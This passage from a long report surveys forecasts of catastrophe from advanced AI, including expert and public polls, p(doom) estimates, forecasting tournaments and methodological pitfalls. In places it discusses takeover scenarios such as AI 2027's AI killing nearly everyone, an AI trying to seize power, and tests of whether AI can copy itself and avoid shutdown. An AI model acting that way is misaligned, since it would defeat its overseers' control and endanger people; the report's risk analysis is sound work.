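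Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse. If a private company builds an aligned superintelligence, one to ten people might control it, whereas under the treaty nobody would have one. They also acknowledge that a member state might run a secret project. Their argument is convincing if superintelligence is close and would give its owner a decisive advantage. It is much less convincing to people who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expect many competing systems and slow change, because they would see the treaty as creating new surveillance powers to prevent a monopoly that wasn't coming.

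Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, so they suggest starting with transparency measures and building up. Delay would make the treaty harder to enforce, because the draft depends on stopping before anyone trains an AI that can do much of AI research by itself. After that, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require far more intrusive inspections.

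### What the response to Hugging Face shows

Companies responded to the attack within weeks, with measures that took time and money, so pessimists who expected them to ignore it were wrong. But the companies chose each measure themselves and can reverse it, and none of the measures has stopped the leading developers from releasing stronger models. If Amodei's deadline is about right, the United States will probably reach it with promises, auditors and whatever laws Congress can pass without major opposition.

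The reviewer's 60% therefore looks high if the autumn of 2026 is typical. Halving it to 30% would raise the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI from 2.6% to about 4.5%. But the reviewer had in mind a more frightening event, such as an AI caught trying to seize power, and voters and legislators might react very differently to that than to a break-in that hurt nobody.

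## What surveys of experts, forecasters and the public say

Most of the probabilities quoted so far come from individual writers who have thought a great deal about AI, and whose views may be unusual for that reason. Surveys put similar questions to hundreds or thousands of people. AI researchers and trained forecasters mostly consider a good outcome more likely than a bad one, but how much more likely depends on who answers and on the wording of the question.

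### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace's research project, AI Impacts, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. In the first round, which had 352 respondents, it asked how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humanity in the long run. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median probability for each of the five steps:

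| Long-run effect on humanity | Median probability, 2016 |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% |

The medians add up to only 80% because AI Impacts calculated each one separately, and the median respondent for one outcome may not be the median respondent for another. Even so, the medians for the two good outcomes add up to three times the total for the two bad ones.

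In the October 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Of these, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48) held both views. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

AI Impacts published the newest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but collected the answers in December 2024. It emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. In one question, it asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and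 severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

A few very worried people can raise the mean well above the median. If seven researchers answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 25% and 70%, their median would be 10% and their mean 18.3%, the same as the survey's figures, though only one of them would think disaster more likely than not.

The median answer to this question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Researchers became somewhat more worried, but the doubling exaggerates the change. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave an answer of at least 10%, depending on the question, compared with 51% in 2024 across three versions of the extinction question.

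### Doubts about the extinction question

After the 2023 round, a critic objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* to how AI Impacts had framed its question about extinction. AI Impacts replied in its *FAQ* that respondents saw four differently worded questions about such outcomes, and the median was 5% on three of them and 10% on the other. This is a good answer to the charge that a single phrase produced the result. But all four questions mentioned extinction, so they can't show whether researchers would have raised the subject themselves.

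*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by a team at University College London. The team asked, "What worries you most about AI?", and only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. On whether AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes, "Our survey suggests not".

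Someone can think there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about something that is already happening. Similarly, in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals, yet half of respondents gave extinction or something like it at least a 10% chance.

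The London team also asked the 4,260 researchers to weigh AI's benefits against its risks. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits, 33% thought the two roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. A person could think them roughly equal because both seem small, so the 33% is not necessarily support for even odds.

The results also depend on who answers. About one in ten of the people AI Impacts emailed in 2024 replied, and nobody knows whether the rest are less worried. If the rest would have given an average of 5%, the average for everyone invited would be about 6% (0.1 × 18.3 + 0.9 × 5), a third of the published 18.3%. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, but they could only compare what AI Impacts knew about people who never answered, which didn't include how worried they were. The sample probably also contains too few people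 from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Replies from Evan Hubinger's colleagues at Anthropic might have raised the average.

### What the LEAP panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, company leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected a somewhat or very positive effect.

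In the next two waves the institute asked for forecasts under different assumptions about progress by 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June, covered risks, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes. The tenth, from 16 June to 7 July, covered benefits and appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The table gives the median expert's answers:

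| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The panel expects rapid progress to bring both longer lives and a much greater risk of disaster. The two are hard to weigh against each other, because a catastrophe that kills "more than 10%" of humanity could kill just over a tenth of people or all of them. The forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into adopting protective rules before one that large happened.

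The expected benefits are large but well below Amodei's hopes that lifespans will double and poor countries' economies will grow 20% a year. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects economic growth in 2050 of 5% in rich countries, up from about 2% in recent decades, and close to 6% in developing ones. The panel also expects little improvement in life satisfaction. The world average was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most median forecasts put it at about 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040, regardless of how AI develops. Some forecasters pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor Covid had changed the average much.

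Estimates of the chance of an AI disaster depend heavily on how much harm counts as a disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, the experts think there is a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 15% chance by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25).

That is hard to reconcile with *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which 272 experts gave each of 18 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carries on as usual. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The two panels could still agree if the 18 risks overlap almost completely, or if the 272 experts were counting losses that build up slowly, such as those from unemployment, which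 wouldn't count as a single event. Otherwise, the 272 experts are far more worried about the next few years than the other panel.

The table also doesn't show how likely rapid progress is. Ignoring the cases in between, someone who thinks slow and rapid progress are equally likely would put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 6%, and someone who is 90% sure of rapid progress would put it at about 9%. There is some reason to favor the higher figure. In the eighth wave, the median expert expected the best model's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's at 3.1 hours.

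### Vote shares and other effects of wording

In LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. The institute then reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of panelists, not a probability.

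A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*, pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. An election forecast that gives a candidate 55% of the vote, for instance, doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning. The same problem can hide a large disagreement between forecasters:

- Ana thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, in which case 90% of the panel would recognise it. Otherwise 5% would still choose "rapid". Her average is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5%, or 22%.
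- Ben is certain that progress will be moderate, but he expects 22% of the panel to call it rapid because people judge these things differently. He also answers 22%.

Ana thinks rapid progress is a real possibility, while Ben rules it out. The problem would disappear if the panel were sure to be unanimous in 2030, because a 20% chance of rapid progress would then produce an average share of 20%.

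By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. One of the report's writers defended the format because it gives the institute something to score forecasts against, so it can reward accurate ones. That is a good reason to ask the question, but the answer still isn't the probability that the scenario will happen. The later waves don't have this flaw because the institute asked directly for the probability of a catastrophe.

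Another objection in the forum post was that even the slow scenario required substantial progress, including AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. There was no option for a standstill. The report's writer replied that people who expected a standstill could choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. By late 2026 the objection is much weaker, at least for software.

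The answer format can affect estimates even more than the scenarios people are given. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X", next to examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller. The report's writer described this as a problem with measuring very low probabilities, separate from the general effect of wording. A person who writes "5%" may only mean "small". This makes the 5% medians from AI Impacts weaker evidence, but it can't explain why 26% of its 2024 respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 25% chance.

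AI Impacts has also found smaller effects from how a question is asked. In 2023, researchers asked to name the year in which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. When AI Impacts described an argument for an intelligence explosion within five years, the median respondent gave it an "even chance" of being broadly correct, but the median probability that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of human-level AI was 20%.

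### Public opinion

The public is more worried than experts about some things and less worried about others. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

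Many people who answered "somewhat likely" to the YouGov question may have meant little more than "possible", so the poll doesn't show that most Americans think AI will probably kill everyone. LEAP's public respondents gave a median probability of only 35% to an AI event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050, a category that includes the end of humanity. The two samples differ, though, and the YouGov question had no deadline.

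Naked Science and Russian Field polled 1,800 adults in Russia from 3 to 6 November 2026 on whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Fifty-nine percent said definitely or probably justified, 31% said exaggerated and 10% couldn't say. The answers have the same ambiguity, because someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of losing control could reasonably call the fear justified.

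Surveys also differ on how hopeful the American public is. Portfolio reports that in 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years, the same period LEAP used. Pew found that 56% of AI experts expected a positive effect, close to LEAP's 57.5%, but only 17% of the public did, compared with 42.0% in LEAP. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in about a year, so the difference probably comes from the wording of the questions or from who joined LEAP's public sample.

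Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 59% of people surveyed across many countries in 2025 said AI products and services offer more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% the year before. The question was about today's products and did not cover where AI will lead.

### What individual p(doom) figures refer to

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several well-known people then gave their own estimates of the risk or had older ones quoted, including Hubinger, whose estimate the L.A. Times reported. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* attributes a 10% estimate to Geoffrey Hinton but quotes him as saying only "It doesn't seem unreasonable to me", which is a weaker claim.

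Others described the risk without giving a number. Nate Soares called the death of everyone on the planet "the most likely outcome" (quoted in Scripps News, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (reported in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

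The table lists these estimates and others, with the event each person seems to have meant:

| Person | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Prakash Narayanan | "literally zero", after first allowing up to 5% | Doom by 2050, which for him excludes people moving into silicon bodies |
| Noah Smith | 0.1% | p(doom), with no event specified |
| Reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book | 2.6% | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone |
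| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI kills all humans, possibly within a decade |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | Human extinction from AI within the next decade |
| Elon Musk | 20% | Destruction of humanity, as Gunitsky reports it |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Destruction of humanity, as Gunitsky reports it |
| Scott Alexander | 20–33% | Human extinction from AI, as Pinker reports it |
| Paul Christiano (2023) | 46% | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI |
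| Nate Soares | No number; "the most likely outcome" | Everyone on the planet dies |

Averaging the figures in this column would be misleading because they don't all refer to the same outcome. Christiano's 46% covers far more than death, and his 20% for most people dying is close to Musk's figure. The people listed also aren't a representative sample, since journalists quote those who have something alarming or defiant to say.

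In the Scripps News article, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Adding a deadline makes an estimate only slightly more falsifiable. If Smith's 0.1% covered the same decade as Hubinger's estimate, ten years without extinction would be 99.9% likely on Smith's figure and about 90% likely on Hubinger's or Hinton's, so that outcome would barely help show which estimate was better.

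### Whether the surveys support even odds

Several results here are close to 50%, but most of them are percentages of people who hold a view. For example, 53% of Americans think AI is likely to destroy humanity, and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similar. These figures measure how common a worry is, so they don't show that anyone thinks good and bad outcomes are equally likely.

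The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked the audience a lightly adapted version of the AI Impacts question on extinction and disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the average estimate before the event was 50.5%, against 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The organisers suggest three likely reasons for the gap. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. The organisers had also added a note about "unimpeded" AI, which may have led people to imagine that nobody would step in to prevent a disaster. Finally, AI had progressed rapidly in the two years between the surveys.

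The five-step question tests the even-odds claim more broadly than the extinction question does, and the answers don't support it. In 2023, 68% of researchers gave more probability to good outcomes than to bad ones. The other 32% either considered the two equally likely or thought bad outcomes more likely.

Those answers predate the agents of 2026 and the attack on Hugging Face. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, gives the results of a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, taken between 1 and 9 October 2026. About 50 of them expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity, 20 expected a somewhat negative effect and 10 an extremely negative one. Even if Cybernews had chosen the respondents at random, there were so few that the true share of optimists could easily be ten points higher or lower.

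## What scenarios can show and why forecasters disagree

The estimated probabilities of disaster collected so far range from zero to 46%, although the forecasters have mostly seen the same scenarios and news. They disagree partly because they turn scenarios into probabilities differently, and partly because they started with different assumptions.

### Why detail makes a story more convincing and less likely

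In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment about an imaginary woman called Linda. They described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination. They asked people which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, which can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If 5% of women like Linda are bank tellers and 80% of those are feminists, then only 4% of women like Linda are feminist bank tellers. The extra detail makes the description sound more like Linda, and people mistake the resemblance for likelihood.

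Detail has the same effect in AI scenarios. After the AI in *AI 2027* has killed nearly everyone, it keeps human-like creatures in imitation offices, where they approve of everything they see. The offices are memorable, but a takeover that includes them can't be more probable than a takeover in general. Detail is still useful because writers who have to decide who does what, and when, expose assumptions that readers can't see in a bare percentage. Readers can then pick out the step that looks wrong.

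In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, published soon after *AI 2027*, Gary Marcus admired the story as a thriller but called it a "house of improbable longshots". He supposed that it required eight independent events, each with a 5% chance, which he considered generous. The chance of all eight happening would then be 0.05⁸, or about four in 100 billion.

Marcus's calculation gives the probability that the whole story happens as written and on time, but most readers want to know whether AI might take over in some way, at some point. Marcus says that if one unlikely step happens late, the timetable moves back. His calculation would count a takeover in 2036 as a miss, even if it were just as deadly. The steps also aren't independent, since a breakthrough that produced one of the fictional models would make the next more likely.

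His 5% estimate looks too low for at least the first step. He thought there was little chance of reliable agents that truly advance AI research by the end of 2025, and he expected such systems to remain demonstrations for years. By May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. That isn't quite the same achievement, but it is close enough, and came soon enough, that "longshot" was inaccurate.

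### Chains of steps and lists of routes

If a disaster requires ten steps and each has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If there are three independent routes to disaster and each has a 15% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. A disaster can therefore be much less likely than each step it requires, or much more likely than any single route to it.

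Optimists tend to estimate the chance of disaster by multiplying the probabilities of the steps they think it requires, such as someone building a superintelligence, the system acquiring a dangerous goal and its developers missing the problem. Pessimists do the same for survival, which they think requires developers to solve alignment, rivals to hold back and governments to react in time. Both calculations are valid. The two sides disagree about which outcome will happen unless a series of events prevents it, and arithmetic can't settle that.

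Splitting an event into more steps can also distort the estimate of its probability. Suppose the true chance of an event is 50%. A forecaster who divides it into ten steps should give the steps an average probability of about 93%, because 0.93¹⁰ is close to 50%. But people are often reluctant to go above 90%, and ten steps at 90% each give an estimate of 35%, while twenty give 12%.

Pessimists can make the opposite mistake. Someone who gives each of twenty possible disasters a cautious 5% chance implies a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), if they are independent. Either side can guard against its mistake by also estimating the probability of the whole event directly, and looking for the reason if the two answers are far apart.

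### Two attempts to argue it out

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics made forecasts, then refined them in teams. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the institute paid participants for writing persuasive reasons and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

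The final group medians, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, were these:

| By 2100, from any cause | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, in which at least a tenth of humanity dies | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. People who were more worried about AI were also, on average, more worried about engineered diseases and nuclear war, so some of the disagreement may reflect different views of how dangerous the world is in general.

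Several participants blamed the format. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the question, and that most of his dozen or so teammates were anonymous. Another doubted that written comment threads were adequate for such a complicated subject.

The institute removed most of these obstacles in a follow-up in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited only 22 people from opposite ends of the range and gave them eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports these medians:

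| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters and 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that beats people in over 95% of economically relevant fields, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
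| Date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Many participants said that even these small changes didn't come from the arguments they had heard. Yet the groups nearly agree on whether very capable AI will arrive this century, and they have fairly similar views on whether AI will eventually do severe harm, which here includes a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics think the danger is spread over a thousand years, while the concerned group expects most of it before 2100.

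The institute doubted that the stalemate arose simply because the groups had misunderstood one another, since participants had put in the time and the groups could summarise each other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much of it either. The organisers asked for the best cruxes that would be settled by 2030, and one of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

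The deeper difference was in the groups' starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so a rapid extinction would be extraordinary. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and thought it would be extraordinary for people to stay safe beside something much cleverer. According to a comment on the institute's post, the concerned group's summary of its own view began with the point that "non-extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely". The sceptics left this point out of their summary of that view, although it explains why the concerned group doesn't regard extinction as the end of a long, improbable chain of events.

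Social ties may also have kept people from changing their views. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The concerned participants were all referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, or by the wider effective altruism community, so they weren't a typical sample of experts. With 11 people in each group, the medians are rough.

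### What people disagree about when they argue in public

The collaboration took months of work from a few volunteers. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find the sources of disagreement without involving the people who disagreed. In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025, they used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and early 2026, and to sort each claim by type, such as claims about present facts or claims about cause and effect.

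For existential risk, they compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, about 9,200 pairs. In about 7,500 of them the conclusions couldn't both be true. The models then looked for the root of each conflict, meaning a disagreement that would remain even if the others went away:

| Kind of claim | Share of all claims made | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
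| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers spent much of their time on present facts but seldom disagreed about them. They disagreed far more about how AI development works and what will happen next. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good AI systems available to contain bad ones, while Yampolskiy thinks a failure would leave no second chance. Koçak and colleagues summarise the debate as design versus emergence. Optimists see AI as an artefact whose makers can foresee and control what it does, while pessimists think its makers can't predict its abilities or failures.

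This is encouraging because research can test claims about causes, whereas a clash of values might need a compromise. In a small sample on AI companionship, the same method gave a different result, with speakers arguing more about what counts as a real relationship.

The percentages depend on language models' judgement at nearly every step. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which shows only that the models reported the arguments faithfully. Sorting the disagreements by type is harder, and speakers leave values unstated more often than facts, so the models had to infer them. The adversarial collaboration is a useful check because its participants had weeks to raise moral differences and still disagreed mainly about how the future would unfold.

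### Track records in both directions

A strong point in the sceptics' favour, made in a comment on the collaboration, is that an argument with many steps probably isn't good enough if it fails to persuade smart people chosen for their good predictions. How much weight this deserves depends on how well those people predict AI.

By the autumn of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned in 2022 to what then happened in AI:

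| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. Both also expected much faster progress than occurred in clean hydrogen and in machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. But the four AI results largely have one cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one forecasting error than to four separate ones.

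Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither did better, as individuals, than a simple rule that extends the current trend. Forecasters' short-run accuracy also had no clear relationship with how worried they were about long-run risk. The record therefore greatly weakens the sceptics' claim to special authority on AI, but it doesn't show that more worried forecasters deserve that authority instead.

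Forecasters underestimated AI progress again after the tournament. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how well the best model would do on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. A reader pointed out that the score meant solving five of 15 problems, so luck could have played a part.

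Executives and other prominent people have erred in the opposite direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five well-known predictions that had come due by September 2026 and counts four as failures:

- Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, so people should stop training them.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
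- Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by then.
- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The fifth, Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Christiano that AI could win Olympiad gold by 2025, came true.

The site is anonymous, relies on AI models to check its verdicts, and picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its one-in-five success rate is weak evidence of how often such forecasters are right. Some verdicts are also harsh. It counts Hinton as wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, but his forecast was about how well the software would perform. Amodei's forecast looks early rather than baseless, since Claude's share of Anthropic's code passed 80% within months of the deadline, though one AI company's code is hardly typical.

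Forecasters have underestimated how well AI would do on tests, and company leaders have overestimated how soon it would change work. Musk's prediction is the exception, because it concerned what AI could do and was still wrong. *AI 2027* combined steep trends with rapid effects, and progress in 2025 ran at about two-thirds of the pace it predicted. Readers of a new forecast could therefore reasonably expect AI to reach a given test score sooner than the typical forecaster says, and to affect society later than the typical executive says.

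### What AI forecasters can and cannot do

AI systems have recently become good forecasters. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter on forecasting, reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found the best AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled people on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. In the summer round of the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, while the contest was still running. The newsletter's writer works with one of the companies that build these agents, but he is cautious about the results and compares them to exhibition matches. The agents' main advantage is speed. One read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. They can also be overconfident and sometimes misapply the rules of probability.

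Such contests consist mainly of questions whose answers will soon be known. The debate about AI's future needs other kinds of forecast. Scott Alexander reviews AI's progress on these in his blog Astral Codex Ten, after talking with staff at the institute. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The staff expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still behind the best superforecasters.

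Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead anyone who uses it to choose a policy. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and governments are more likely to pause its development if they see signs of danger:

| | If AI is dangerous | If AI is fairly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments pause | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe after a pause | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe without a pause | 40% | 2% |

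A pause halves the risk of catastrophe whether AI is very dangerous or less so. But a forecaster told only that governments have paused would infer that AI is probably dangerous and put the risk at about 18%. Told that they haven't paused, the same forecaster would say about 9%. A minister who compared the two numbers would wrongly conclude that pausing doubles the risk. Forecasters can avoid this error by making a separate forecast for each combination of the factors that influence both the choice and the result. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a panel of people to forecast but feasible for a machine. The institute is testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

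AI forecasters also share people's weakness at forecasting AI. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved math problems, within the year, and Alexander counts that among their failures. Asking a system to assume that AI will progress quickly doesn't help much, because it raises all its AI estimates without working out the consequences. Long-range forecasts are even harder to assess because scoring them can take decades, and the one encouraging study that Alexander mentions, of 25-year forecasts, tested only people. So even if an AI system predicts elections well, it has no track record to support its p(doom) for 2100.

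### Whether one number can describe a choice

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, takes the risk seriously but rejects the idea of a p(doom). In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he calls the concept "badly misleading" because the outcome depends on what people choose to do. Humanity could make choices that lead almost inevitably to disaster, or others that make disaster extremely unlikely. He became frustrated with the term after hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own decisions did not affect the number.

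People can forecast choices too. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if companies race and 5% if they coordinate, and there is a 70% chance that they race. The overall risk is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 5%, or 15.5%. This is a good forecast for an insurer or anyone else who can't affect the decision. The head of an AI company, however, can't learn from the 15.5% figure that coordination would cut the risk from 20% to 5%. Nielsen's objection is therefore a strong reason not to give people with influence only a single number, but it doesn't show that such numbers are meaningless.

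A forecast of catastrophe may also turn out wrong because people believed it. Nielsen points out that a truly convincing argument for catastrophe would probably lead people to prevent it. He describes two other obstacles to arguing for the risk through scenarios. A fully detailed account of how to end the world would show people how to do it, so responsible writers stay vague, and critics then dismiss them for it. And any plan that a human writer can spell out doesn't need superhuman intelligence. Marcus complains that *AI 2027* never explains how its later models work. That is a fair criticism of a story offered as a forecast, but people couldn't write down all of a superintelligence's methods even if the danger were real. Nielsen adds that the same obstacles make it hard to argue convincingly against the risk.

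Another objection to a single number is that it hides how much is unknown. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have one on each of three others. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Giving the range "17% to 67%" tells a decision-maker more than picking a figure in between. However, a range that wide is less helpful for choosing between two policies unless their ranges hardly overlap.

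### Results that would narrow the disagreement

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would be at least three times as fast during some two-year period before 2029 as it was on average from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When they were asked to assume that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians moved to 20.5% and 18%, which removes most of the gap. Assuming that AI could beat people at research tasks lasting about a day would change the forecasts little, because many participants already expected this by 2027. Whether AI can complete a month of research is therefore one of the most useful things to measure.

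The same forecasters would still disagree about the consequences. The experts put the chance of each of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of Covid, above 18%, and the superforecasters below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed that progress became three or even ten times as fast, but the gap remained. The superforecasters doubted that faster research would overcome physical barriers or prevent people from stepping in. The groups were tiny and some individual answers differed by factors of thousands, so METR calls the results only suggestive.

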